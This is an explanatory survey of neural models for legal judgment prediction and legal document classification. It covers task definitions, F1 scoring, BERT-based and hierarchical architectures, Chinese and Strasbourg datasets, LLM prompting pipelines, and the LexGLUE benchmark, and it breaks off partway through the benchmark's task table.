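# Legal judgment prediction and legal document classification with neural models

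## What is predicted, from which documents, and how it is scored

Legal document classification assigns labels, such as a topic or a clause type, to laws, contracts, court opinions and filings. Legal judgment prediction predicts a court's outcome (a violation, a charge, a sentence or a winner) from a description of the case. Since about 2017, researchers have increasingly used neural networks for both. These are programs with many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program gives the right answers on examples. The two tasks are technically nearly the same, since both take text and output a label. But unlike a contract clause's type, which exists once the clause is drafted, a case's outcome doesn't exist until the court decides, and this causes much of the difficulty in measuring judgment prediction.

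*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark assembled from seven English legal datasets, contains an example of each task. The first is a provision from a contract in the public filings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It says that if one provision is invalid, the others remain in force, and that a court should adjust an excessive provision rather than void it. The correct label is "Severability", one of 100 clause types. A lawyer would see this at a glance, and the answer depends only on the text of the provision.

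In the second example, an association published a book on the Basque Country in four languages in 1987. The French interior ministry banned it the following year as a threat to public order, and border police turned back more than two thousand copies. The association complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears claims that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The model's input is the numbered paragraphs of the Court's own account of these events, and the labels are the right to a fair trial and freedom of expression. Judges decided those labels, which the events alone do not settle.

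### The documents in a case

Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, describe how a complaint proceeds at the European Court of Human Rights. The applicant posts an application, which at first only the applicant's side and the Court have. A single judge rejects most applications on formal grounds, such as a missed deadline. For the rest, a committee of three judges or a Chamber of seven usually decides whether the complaint is admissible. In 2020 the Court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible and decided another 1,901, grouped into 762 cases. A dataset built only from judgments on the merits therefore covers a small and unusual part of the complaints the Court receives.

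The Court "communicates" roughly 15 to 20% of applications to the government, sending a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, together with questions. In 2014, for example, it asked Hungary whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. For cases communicated since 2000, the Court publishes these summaries online, often years before it gives judgment. Courts rarely publish such documents while a case is still open. After receiving the summary and questions, the government submits its observations. The judgment comes last, and its facts section includes the state's side and whatever the investigation established.

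In lower courts, the facts can change much more during the proceedings. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, point out that each party refines its account in response to the other's, and that witnesses may depart from their earlier statements at a hearing. The court must then decide which version to accept and which facts matter under the rules it considers relevant. The facts section of a judgment is therefore a product of the proceedings and did not exist when they began. The same holds for datasets that appear to contain the parties' own words. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a collection of UK Employment Tribunal cases, the "facts" and "claims" are the judges' summaries of what the claimants and respondents stated before or during the hearing.

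Access to the earlier documents depends on the country and the reader's role. A law firm has its own written submissions. A person thinking of applying to Strasbourg has their own account of events and perhaps the decisions of the national courts, usually in the national language. Researchers often have neither, which is why most groups have worked with judgments. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, note that researchers can rarely get claim forms, response forms and full case files from the Employment Tribunal, while the written decisions are public. Court records in the United States are more accessible, but they cost money. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, obtained 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 civil cases through commercial providers, and could follow each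 case from the complaint through the answer and the motions to the court's orders.

### Three tasks under one name

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, distinguish and name three tasks that papers call "prediction" of court decisions. The Basque book can illustrate all three.

*Outcome identification* means finding the outcome in a judgment text that states it. Here the model would receive the whole judgment on the book, including the part where the Court rules on whether France breached the Convention. This is a form of information extraction and is useful for compiling statistics. It is harder than it sounds where judges word their rulings freely. Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically identifying eviction cases and outcomes within case law of Dutch Courts*, first searched for words such as "eviction"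 and "cancellation" near the end of each judgment. This method was right in 86% of 912 cases, but it marked 103 of the 292 cases where eviction was refused as evictions, because a sentence saying that eviction is unnecessary also contains the word "eviction". A trained classifier given the last 2,500 characters of each judgment was right in 92% of a separate set of 350 cases.

*Outcome-based categorisation* means sorting decided cases by outcome, using only the parts of the judgment that do not state the outcome. The model would receive the paragraphs on the book, the ban and the copies stopped at the border, but not the Court's reasoning or ruling. LexGLUE uses this version of the task. Whoever wrote those paragraphs already knew the outcome, or nearly knew it, when writing them.

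*Outcome forecasting* means predicting a decision using only information that existed before it was made. For the book, that could be the association's application, or a summary communicated to the French government if there was one. To keep later information out, Lera and colleagues drop the filing that records how a case ended and everything else filed on or after the date of that filing. They also compare each case only with cases that had ended before it began, because a lawyer at the time could not have known about the others.

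The confusion comes partly from the word "prediction", which in machine learning covers any label that a model gives to an example it has not seen, even if the answer is already public. Medvedeva and McBride argue that the problem is more than terminology, since a lawyer who wants the outcome of a decided case can read the judgment. They reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023 and found 12 whose data suited the prediction of future decisions. Three more might have qualified, but their data were private. Categorising decided cases is still useful, for example to find which facts and arguments tend to accompany a violation, but the scores do not show how well the same model would do on a pending case.

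### What counts as an outcome

The choice of labels also shapes the task. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* labels each tribunal case as a win, loss or partial win for the claimant, or as "other". Watson and colleagues label each claim separately, because one judgment may uphold a complaint of unfair dismissal and reject one of discrimination. Their 13,253 judgments contain 33,158 claims. Lera and colleagues add a label for settlement, which ended 34% of their cases and which the labels "plaintiff wins" and "defendant wins" do not cover.

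For cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the usual output is a list with a one for each article of the Convention that the state violated and a zero for every other article. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* (2022) points out that a zero can mean two very different things in law. A lawyer first claims breaches of certain articles, and the judges then decide which of those claims to accept, so an article gets a zero if the judges rejected the claim or if nobody made it.

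### Training and testing

Nearly all the models are trained by supervised learning, which uses documents whose labels are already known. The model predicts a label for each training document, and the training procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After many passes, the model may fit the training documents very well, partly by memorising them. Researchers therefore report its score on a separate test set that they don't use in training. They use a third set, the development set, to choose settings.

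If documents are split at random, a model can be trained on cases from 2018 and tested on cases from 2012. Chalkidis and colleagues instead split the Strasbourg cases by date, with 9,000 for training (2001 to 2016), then 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing (2017 to 2019). Watson and colleagues keep all claims from one judgment in the same set, because otherwise the test set would include facts that had already appeared in training with another claim from that judgment.

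Classifying a case using text from its own judgment is categorisation, not forecasting, even if the data are split by date so that the test cases are later than the training cases.

Tasks also differ in how many labels a document may have. A document has exactly one label in a multi-class task, as with the 100 clause types, but may have several or none in a multi-label task. Labelling cases with articles of the Convention is multi-label, and the case about the Basque book has two labels.

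### F1, and what it hides

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It is a poor guide when a label is rare: if 10 documents in 100 have the label, a program that never assigns it is 90% accurate. Most papers on these tasks therefore report F1, which uses three counts for each label. True positives (TP) are documents that have the label and receive it. False positives (FP) receive it wrongly, and false negatives (FN) have it but do not receive it. Precision is TP/(TP+FP), the share of assigned labels that are correct. Recall is TP/(TP+FN), the share of documents with the label that the model finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either is low:

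F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose a model sorts 100 documents, each of which may have label A, label B, both or neither.

| | Documents with the label | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label A | 90 | 81 | 9 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Label B | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.29 |

Micro-F1 and macro-F1 are two common ways to combine the rows, and here they give different scores for the same model's answers. Micro-F1 adds up the counts (TP 83, FP 11, FN 17) before computing F1, which gives 166/194, or 0.86. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores, 0.900 and 0.286, which gives 0.59.

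The micro-F1 of 0.86 does not show that the model misses eight out of ten documents with label B. If A is a common type of violation and B a rare one, the score would badly mislead a person with a complaint of type B. The macro-F1 of 0.59 reflects this failure but does not show which label the model handles poorly, and it can change sharply with a few predictions. If the model had found just two more of the B documents, macro-F1 would have risen to 0.70, while micro-F1 would have risen only from 0.86 to 0.87.

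Neither micro-F1 nor macro-F1 counts the cases where a model correctly withholds a label. Only ten documents lack label A, and the model wrongly gives it to nine of them. A program that ignored the text and always assigned A and never B would beat the model with a micro-F1 of 0.90, but its macro-F1 would be 0.47. An F1 score means little without the label frequencies and the score of a trivial rule like this one for comparison.

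Documents with no label need special treatment, because correctly predicting no label adds nothing to any of the three counts. In the LexGLUE task on violated articles, 11.5% of cases have no label. Chalkidis and colleagues add an artificial "none" label during scoring, so that a model gets credit for recognising a case without a violation.

### A short history

In 1897 the American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as a prediction of what courts will do. *A model for predicting court decisions on child custody* dates the research field to the late 1950s, and Medvedeva and McBride cite Lawlor (1963) and Mackaay and Robillard (1974) among the early work. The US Supreme Court became the most common subject, with statistical studies by Nagel in 1965, Ruger and colleagues in 2004 and Katz and colleagues in 2017. The model in the 2017 study, *A general approach for predicting the behavior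 of the Supreme Court*, predicted 70.2% of the Court's decisions correctly. The Court is popular partly because experts have coded its cases by hand in a database with some 240 variables, and few other courts have a comparable resource.

Working from text removed the need to code cases by hand. A 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Aletras and colleagues started a line of work on the court's judgments. Neural networks followed from about 2017, and many were trained on Chinese criminal cases to predict the relevant law articles, the charge and the prison term. China's courts publish millions of cases online, and the CAIL2018 dataset, released in 2018, contains more than two million. By 2023, 78 of the 171 papers in Medvedeva and McBride's review used Chinese cases. From 2020, several groups trained language models on legal text before training them on a particular task. In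 2026, Watson and colleagues also tested DeepSeek, a general-purpose language model, giving it the claim, a summary of the facts and at most five solved examples.

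## How neural models read a legal document and predict a verdict

### Counting words

The simplest useful classifier counts words and ignores grammar. It lists the most frequent words and short word sequences in the training documents, then turns each document into a row of numbers, one for each entry on the list. In LexGLUE, Chalkidis and colleagues use sequences of one to three words, so "police", "police officers" and "police officers beat" can each have an entry.

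Raw counts would favour words that appear everywhere. TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for this by multiplying each count by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the term. A common version is:

weight = count in this document × log(all documents / documents containing the term)

Suppose there are 9,000 training cases. A word that occurs in all of them has a weight of log(1) = 0 however often it appears, and "applicant" comes close to this because it occurs in nearly all Strasbourg judgments. A word that occurs in only 90 cases has a weight of log(100), or about 4.6, for each appearance.

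A linear classifier multiplies each weight by a coefficient and adds up the results. "Bruises" might have a positive coefficient for the prohibition of torture and "newspaper" a negative one. If the total is above zero, the document gets the label. Researchers usually choose a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to find coefficients that leave the widest gap between documents with the label and those without it. For a task with several labels, they can train one classifier per label.

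The SVM has no length limit, and anyone can look up which terms raised a label's score for a document. But a term has the same coefficient wherever it appears. "The officers struck the applicant" and "the applicant struck the officers" contain the same words, and the longer sequences that differ may be too rare to be included as terms. Even so, on LexGLUE's task of sorting US Supreme Court opinions by topic, the SVM beats every neural model pre-trained only on general text.

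### From tokens to a label

Most neural classifiers in this field build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Its standard version has 12 layers and 110 million adjustable weights. During pre-training, BERT learns to predict hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. Researchers then fine-tune it for one task by adding a small output layer and continuing the training on labelled documents.

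A tokenizer first splits the document into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is several. *Toward Improving Attentive Neural Networks in Legal Text Processing* (2022) compares a general vocabulary with one built from legal text. The general vocabulary splits "rescinded" into three tokens, while the legal one splits it into two, "rescind" and an ending. But the legal vocabulary also splits "concluded" and "obtained", which the general one keeps whole.

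The model then looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers, for each token and adds information about the token's position. Each of the 12 layers updates all the vectors using attention. For every token, the layer computes how much weight to give each token in the text and mixes their vectors in those proportions. The word "executed" can therefore have different vectors in a sentence about a contract and a sentence about a prisoner.

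To get a single vector for the whole document, the tokenizer puts an extra marker token in front of the text. This token has no meaning of its own, but attention mixes information from all the other tokens into its vector. The output layer computes a score for each label from that vector, h:

score of label i = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

Training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant bᵢ. As with TF-IDF, the classifier is linear, but its inputs are 768 features computed by the network instead of thousands of word counts.

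How the scores become probabilities depends on the task. In a multi-class task, such as sorting contract clauses, the model applies softmax, which makes the labels compete:

pᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

In a multi-label task, such as predicting violated articles, it applies a sigmoid to each score separately:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−scoreᵢ))

If a model gives three labels scores of 2, 1 and −2, softmax converts them to 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, which add up to one, and the model picks the first label. The sigmoid converts the same scores to 0.88, 0.73 and 0.12, and with the usual threshold of 0.5 the model assigns the first two labels.

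Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. With softmax, the loss is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.33 if the first label is correct and 4.33 if the third is, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a hesitant one. With sigmoids, the loss is a sum over all labels, where each label contributes −log(p) if the document has it and −log(1 − p) if it does not.

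### Documents longer than 512 tokens

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, which is usually fewer than 400 English words. Raising the limit takes much more computation because attention compares every token with every other. For 512 tokens, each layer makes about 262,000 comparisons. A text eight times as long, at 4,096 tokens, needs 64 times as many, or about 16.8 million.

A crude way to fit a long document into BERT is to discard everything after token 512. For a European Court of Human Rights case, this may keep only the applicant's background and the start of the events. In preliminary experiments for LexGLUE, Chalkidis and colleagues found that truncation lowered BERT's score by 12.2% on predicting violated articles and 10.6% on predicting allegedly violated articles, compared with a model that had access to more of the text. The loss was only 3.5% on classifying Supreme Court opinions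 by topic, probably because the opening of an opinion reveals its subject.

A better solution is a hierarchical model, which encodes each paragraph separately and then combines the paragraph vectors. The version in LexGLUE accepts up to 64 paragraphs of 128 tokens each, or 8,192 tokens in all. An invented case might have 40 paragraphs, with paragraph 3 describing an arrest, paragraph 17 a beating at the police station, and paragraph 31 the prosecutor's decision to close the investigation.

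The tokenizer cuts each paragraph to 128 tokens, so a paragraph of 200 tokens loses more than a third of its text. BERT processes each of the 40 paragraphs separately, using the same weights, and outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each. As a result, the vector for paragraph 17 may reflect the beating described there, but it can't yet reflect the failed investigation described in paragraph 31.

A second encoder, with only two layers, applies attention among the 40 paragraph vectors, which lets information pass between the paragraphs about the beating and those about the investigation. Max-pooling then reduces the 40 vectors to one by keeping the largest of the 40 values at each of the 768 positions. Some numbers in the final vector may therefore come from paragraph 17 and others from paragraph 31, while a paragraph about the applicant's schooling may contribute very little. The output layer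 turns this vector into ten scores, one for each article in LexGLUE's label set, and the sigmoid turns the scores into probabilities. If only the probability for the prohibition of torture exceeds 0.5, the model predicts that article alone. Training adjusts both encoders and the output layer to reduce the error.

For this case, the paragraph encoder makes about 655,000 comparisons per layer, while full attention over the same 5,120 tokens would make 26 million. But the model can link words in different paragraphs only through the compressed paragraph vectors, which may leave out the details it needs. If paragraph 3 gives a man's rank and paragraph 17 says only that "he" struck the applicant, the model may not connect the two. The second encoder also starts without pre-training and learns only from the labelled cases, which Chalkidis and colleagues suspect lowers the model's scores.

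Sparse attention keeps the document in one piece but skips most of the comparisons between tokens. Two such models, Longformer and BigBird, accept 4,096 tokens. In LexGLUE's settings, each token in Longformer attends to a window of 512 tokens around it, and only the marker token at the start is connected to the whole text. BigBird divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens. Each token attends to three blocks in its neighbourhood, three random blocks and the first two blocks of the document, also 512 tokens in total. The random blocks link distant pages, so information can cross a long document in a few layers.

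These models cut the number of token comparisons for a 4,096-token text from 16.8 million to about 2.1 million. But their windows don't follow paragraph boundaries, and many documents in three of LexGLUE's seven tasks are longer than 4,096 tokens. Neither design is consistently better on those three tasks.

### Strasbourg cases in 2019

*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) introduced the hierarchical version of BERT and made the first comparison of neural models on English-language judgments. Its dataset has about 11,500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The 7,100 training cases and 1,380 development cases date from 1959 to 2013, with equal numbers of violations and non-violations. The 2,998 test cases date from 2014 to 2018, and 66% of them contain a violation, about the same share as in the Court's database. The models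 take the facts section of each case as input, so the task is outcome-based categorisation.

The models had to predict whether the state had violated any article, and then which of 66 articles and protocols it had violated. The comparison includes an SVM and three networks that predate BERT. BiGRU-Att processes the words of the whole case in sequence, in both directions, and then takes a weighted sum of the results. HAN does this at two levels, first for the words in each paragraph and then for the paragraphs. LWAN computes a separate weighted sum for each label. The new model, HIER-BERT, encodes each paragraph with BERT and then takes a weighted sum of the paragraph vectors. LexGLUE's later version uses a second encoder and max-pooling instead.

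| Model | Any violation (macro-F1) | Which articles (micro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 39.7 | – |
| Coin toss | 49.1 | – |
| SVM on word sequences | 71.8 | 50.4 |
| BiGRU-Att | 79.5 | 56.2 |
| HAN | 80.5 | 59.9 |
| LWAN | – | 57.6 |
| HIER-BERT | 82.0 | 60.0 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing word counts with a neural network of any kind. Using BERT and the two-level design raised the score only 2.5 points above BiGRU-Att's on the first task, and HIER-BERT and HAN scored almost the same on the second.

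Plain BERT, with each case cut to 512 tokens, did worse than a coin toss. Its macro-averaged recall was exactly 50%, which is what a program gets by giving every case the same answer. Chalkidis and colleagues blame the truncation, but the training probably failed too, because truncation lowered BERT's performance by only about 12% in the later LexGLUE experiments.

HIER-BERT also failed almost completely on rare violations, which the overall article scores don't show. Its F1 was 8.9 on the 11 articles with fewer than 50 training cases, and another 45 of the 66 articles had no training cases. In a third task, the models estimated how important the Court considered each case, on a scale from 1 to 4. HIER-BERT's average error was 0.437, higher than the 0.369 from always guessing the most common level. But its estimates ranked the cases moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.53, which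 constant guessing can't do.

The score of 82.0 became a reference point for the field, and later scores are often lower. *The Judge Variable* (2025) lists two 2024 studies that applied BERT models to 11,000 and 20,000 Strasbourg cases and reported F1 scores of 69.3 and 71.2. It also reports that an earlier result, 79% accuracy on 584 cases in 2016, was followed by lower accuracy when other groups tried similar methods on more data. The 2024 scores are only loosely comparable with the 82.0 because the balance of violations and non-violations in their datasets is unclear.

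### Pre-training on legal text

Words such as "tort" and "novation" are rare in Wikipedia, and "party" has a different meaning in a contract than in everyday English. This suggested that BERT would do better if it had been trained on legal text before fine-tuning. In *LEGAL-BERT*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020) collected 12 GB of English legal documents for this training. By size, 34% of the text is US contracts, 28% US court cases, 17% EU legislation and 12% UK legislation. The rest comes from the European Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights.

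*LEGAL-BERT: The Muppets straight out of Law School* (2020) tests two ways of adapting BERT to law, continuing the general model's pre-training on legal text and pre-training from scratch with a new legal vocabulary. Both usually beat the general model slightly. The gain was 0.8% on predicting whether a Strasbourg case contains a violation, 2.5% on predicting which articles were violated, and 0.2% on classifying EU laws by topic. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) also finds that versions with continued pre-training perform best on the yes-or-no violation task. Part of the Strasbourg gain may come from contamination, because the pre-training text includes 12,554 Strasbourg cases. That is more than the whole dataset for these two tasks contains, so it probably covers many of the test cases. Pre-training uses no labels, but the model could still have seen the outcomes, because published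 judgments state them.

In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) trained CaseLaw-BERT only on US court decisions. They used 37 GB of text, nearly 3.45 million decisions from all federal and state courts since 1965, and gave the model its own vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. They set aside 10% of the decisions and built their hardest test from them. To rule out longer training as the explanation for any gain, they also gave a general BERT the same number of training steps on Wikipedia.

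Against that stronger baseline, F1 rose from 95.8 to 97.4 at recognising sentences that overrule an earlier case, and from 77.3 to 78.7 at spotting unfair terms in consumer contracts. It rose much more on CaseHOLD, from 62.3 to 69.5. In this test, the model reads a passage from a judgment that cites another case and chooses the correct summary of the cited ruling from five similar ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude that legal pre-training helps most when a task is difficult and its language resembles the pre-training text. Overruling sentences are too easy to identify for it to help much, since judges tend to write "overrule" or "disapprove", and consumer contracts differ too much from court opinions. The benefit on CaseHOLD was also largest with very few labelled examples and shrank as more were added. This makes legal pre-training useful in practice, because labelling takes lawyers' time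 and is therefore expensive.

### Verdicts with linked parts

These datasets represent a Strasbourg verdict as a list of articles, but a criminal verdict has parts that depend on one another. In China, the judge first decides which article of the criminal law applies, then the charge, then the sentence.

Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) built *CAIL2018*, the main dataset for this task, from 5.73 million published criminal documents. They kept only judgments with a single defendant and removed charges and law articles that occurred fewer than 30 times. That left 2,676,075 cases covering 183 articles and 202 charges, and each case includes a prison term. The input is the judgment's description of the facts.

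In the CAIL2018 dataset, the ten most common charges cover 79% of the cases, and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. A simple neural network predicted the charge with 97.6% accuracy, but its macro-averaged recall was only 21.4%, so it missed most cases of most charges. An SVM with TF-IDF was less accurate, at 94.0%, but its macro-averaged recall was much higher, at 56.2%. According to *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018), the organisers of the accompanying competition added a stricter test with 35,922 new documents, which they collected after the participants had confirmed their final models.

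#### TopJudge and the order of decisions

A pipeline can predict all three parts in sequence. One model predicts the article from the facts, a second predicts the charge from the facts and article, and a third predicts the term from the facts, article and charge. Another approach is multi-task learning, where a single encoder feeds three independent output layers. *Legal Judgment Prediction via Topological Learning* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2018) combines the two approaches in a model named TopJudge.

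TopJudge first turns the facts into one vector. Each task then has its own recurrent unit, a small network with an internal state. The article unit starts from the facts alone. The charge unit starts from a state computed from the article unit's final state, and the term unit from a state computed from both:

starting state of task j = sum of (Wᵢⱼ × final state of task i) over the tasks i on which j depends, plus a constant

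The matrices Wᵢⱼ are learned in training. Each unit then processes the facts vector, and a softmax layer gives a probability for each of its labels. For prison terms, the labels are 11 ranges. Training adds the three losses together, so a mistake about the charge also adjusts the part of the network that predicts the article.

On a dataset of 175,744 cases from Peking University's legal database, TopJudge reached a macro-F1 of 70.9 for charges, against 61.7 for multi-task learning and 57.2 for the pipeline. When Zhong and colleagues removed all the links between tasks, the score for charges fell to 60.1. Removing only the link from article to charge had nearly the same effect, so that link accounts for most of the gain from connecting the tasks. Prison terms remained hard to predict, with a macro-F1 of 31.8, partly because the description of the facts can omit things that shorten a sentence,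 such as the defendant's being a minor. On a subset of CAIL2018, TopJudge was slightly less accurate on terms than the pipeline, at 38.3% against 40.0%.

#### Similar charges and early errors

Some charges are easy to confuse. In one test case, a man piled up weeds in a field, set fire to them and started a forest fire. Article 115 of the criminal law covers both arson and negligently causing a fire. The multi-task model chose the right article but the wrong charge, arson. It also predicted one to two years in prison, although arson under this article carries more than ten. TopJudge correctly predicted negligence and a term of at most six months.

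To address this problem, Hu and colleagues (2018) defined ten attributes that separate similar charges and trained a model to predict them together with the charge. For the forest fire, an attribute for intent would determine the charge. But people have to choose and annotate the attributes for each legal system. Other researchers have grouped similar law articles automatically and trained a network to pick out the facts that distinguish the articles within a group. *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network* (2019) applies a related idea to prison terms. It predicts a separate term for each charge and filters the facts separately for each one, since the value of stolen goods matters for theft but not for an assault in the same case.

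Dependencies between tasks also pass errors on. On the CAIL2018 subset, the pipeline's first model chose the right article in 84.7% of cases, so the charge model received a wrong article as fact about 15% of the time. TopJudge passes on a vector instead of a single label, which can preserve the information that another article was almost as likely. Its macro-F1 for charges on this subset was 78.3, against 72.1 for the pipeline. TopJudge also trains the three tasks together, so it is unknown how much of the difference comes from better handling of early errors. Researchers could test this directly by giving both models wrong articles on purpose.

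Consistency between predictions can make a mistake worse. If a model wrongly classifies the forest fire as arson and then applies the law correctly, it should predict more than ten years in prison. The multi-task model's inconsistent prediction of one to two years was closer to the real sentence.

### Claims that judges reject

Strasbourg judges can find a violation only of an article that the applicant has invoked. In the usual labels for Strasbourg models, a zero can therefore mean either that the court rejected a claim under the article or that the applicant never made one. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel, in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, separated these meanings by extracting the full set of claims from the judgments and labelling each article positive (claimed and violated), negative (claimed and rejected) or null (not claimed).

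They then trained standard classifiers to predict either positive or negative outcomes from the facts. The best micro-F1 was 75.06 for positive outcomes but only 10.09 for negative ones, below the 11.12 achieved by random guessing. Such a classifier is useless to a lawyer who wants to know whether a claim will fail, and the usual score of around 75 does not show this.

For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the standard classifiers did not identify a single rejected claim correctly. The training data contain 1,197 rejected claims and 1,031 successful ones, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain this failure. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel suggest a legal reason. A court often accepts a claim because the case resembles earlier successful ones, and classifiers are good at finding resemblance. It often rejects a claim by distinguishing the case, which means pointing to a particular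 fact that sets it apart from the precedents the applicant relies on, so rejected claims, unlike successful ones, may have no typical form.

One example is *Wetjen and Others v. Germany*, in which the authorities took children into care because their religious parents caned them, and the parents complained under the right to family life. The training data included a Swiss case involving religion, alleged domestic violence and a dispute over a child, in which the Court found a violation. It also included a German case in which the state had kept a father from his daughter because the parents quarrelled during visits, and the Court found no violation. A lawyer would see that the state had stepped in to protect a child in both German cases, but on the surface *Wetjen* looks more like the Swiss case. The best standard classifiers got *Wetjen* wrong.

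*Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) points out that successful and rejected claims both bind later courts, but successful claims widen the reach of the law while rejected ones narrow it.

Two models that imitate the court process did better. The *joint model* chooses among positive, negative and null for each article with one softmax, so it cannot predict that an article was both violated and not violated, which the standard classifiers can. It raised the best F1 for positive outcomes to 77.15. The *claim–outcome model* has two parts. One estimates the probability that a lawyer would invoke the article on these facts, and the other the probability that the judges would then find a violation:

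P(positive) = P(claimed) × P(violation if claimed)

P(negative) = P(claimed) × (1 − P(violation if claimed))

If the model estimates a 0.9 probability that a claim was made and a 0.4 probability that such a claim succeeds, the probabilities are 0.36 for a violation, 0.54 for a rejected claim and 0.10 for no claim, so it predicts rejection. The model predicted the outcome of *Wetjen* correctly and raised the best F1 for negative outcomes to 24.01.

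That is still poor, and Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel don't attribute the gain to a better grasp of law. Claims are fairly easy to predict from the facts because they largely follow from the subject of the case, and the model finds the rejected claims by subtracting the successful ones. The same point casts doubt on the high scores for positive outcomes. Most claims in these data succeed at least in part, so a classifier can score well by recognising which article a case is about, without weighing whether the state broke it.

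### Prompting large language models

Large language models such as GPT need no fine-tuning for the task. The user writes a prompt with the facts and an instruction, and the model writes the verdict as text. Early results with direct prompting were poor. *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on CAIL2018 cases. GPT-3.5 named the right charge in 49.65% of them and the right law article in 4.08%, compared with 89.10% and 82.77% for a fine-tuned BERT. GPT-3.5 had to choose among dozens of abstract labels without having learned from labelled cases how the courts apply them.

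A syllogism prompt has the model generate the applicable rule first (whoever negligently causes a serious fire commits this offence), then the relevant facts (the defendant lit weeds and lost control of the fire), and then the conclusion. This gives the user an argument to check as well as a label, but a well-formed argument can still rest on the wrong rule.

Wu and colleagues' system, PLJP, divides the work between a small model and a large one. The large model, GPT-3.5, first summarises the facts under three headings: the defendant's state of mind, the conduct and its results, and circumstances after the event, such as a voluntary surrender. The small model, a fine-tuned classifier, proposes the most likely labels, three in the example prompt. For each one, a search program finds the most similar earlier case with that label. GPT-3.5 then receives the new case and these precedents, with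 instructions to compare them and choose a label. The system predicts the article first and adds it to the prompt for the charge, then adds both to the prompt for the prison term, so here too an early error carries over into later prompts.

With BERT as the small model, PLJP predicted 94.99% of the charges in CAIL2018 correctly, 5.9 percentage points more than BERT alone. The gain for law articles was 4.3 points. GPT-3.5 might have seen these cases in its training text, so Wu and colleagues also collected 1,698 cases from after its training period. On those, accuracy for charges rose from 80.50% with BERT alone to 94.18% with PLJP, so contamination is unlikely to explain the gain. The newer cases don't rule out leakage, because their facts also come from finished judgments.

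More recent pipelines combine more steps, and their accuracy can depend on which texts the model receives. *NyayaRAG* (Nigam, Patnaik and colleagues, 2025) used the small open model Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the Supreme Court of India allowed or rejected an appeal. Given a summary of the judgment, the model was right in 62.27% of cases. Adding the text of the relevant statutes raised this to 67.07%. Adding the cited precedents instead gave 61.73%, slightly lower than with the summary alone, and adding both gave 64.71%.

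But another language model had written the summaries, and it had been prompted to include the court's ruling. The statutes and precedents were the ones the judges cited. When Nigam and colleagues used only the facts, accuracy was 51.13%, and when they added statutes and precedents, it was 50.58%. The gain from retrieval appeared only where the input could already contain the decision. The macro-F1 for the summaries alone, 29.45, is also lower than is possible with two labels at 62% accuracy, so the calculation probably counted a third kind of answer.

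*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) splits Indian appeal documents into smaller pieces before predicting a verdict. It labels each sentence by its function, such as fact, argument or ruling, and summarises the dispute and what each side wants. It then extracts every "decision point", a record of an issue, who decided it, how and why. It uses the points that the present court decided to write up the court's ruling, and compares that ruling with what the appellant had asked for. Finally, it writes an explanation with fixed headings. With GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, it scored an F1 of 81.5 on 3,044 appeals and 80.3 on a second set of only 56. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 76.7 and 78.5. With either model, it beat the previous best system, a language model adapted to Indian law.

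Vichara is far more accurate than NyayaRAG is when given only the facts, but its task is much easier. It collects the deciding court's findings and works out whether they favour the appellant, which is closer to identifying an outcome than forecasting one. A lawyer could use it to sort and summarise decided appeals, but the method needs findings that the court has not yet made in a pending appeal.

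## What LexGLUE and similar benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and test documents for comparing models under the same conditions. Chalkidis and colleagues built LexGLUE because papers on the same legal task often scored models differently, and because legal software companies advertised their systems as accurate, but almost nobody tested them independently. They modeled it on GLUE, a popular benchmark of general English tasks. They wanted public, documented English datasets that were not too small, and tasks that were still hard for the models of the time, since the best models already averaged above 90% on GLUE.

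### Seven tasks

| Task | Source | Input | Label | Training / development / test | Classes | Split by date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR A | European Court of Human Rights | Facts section | Articles violated | 9,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 10, or none | Yes (test 2017–2019) |
| ECtHR B | European Court of Human Rights | Facts section | Articles allegedly violated | 9,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 10, or none | Yes (test 2017–2019) |
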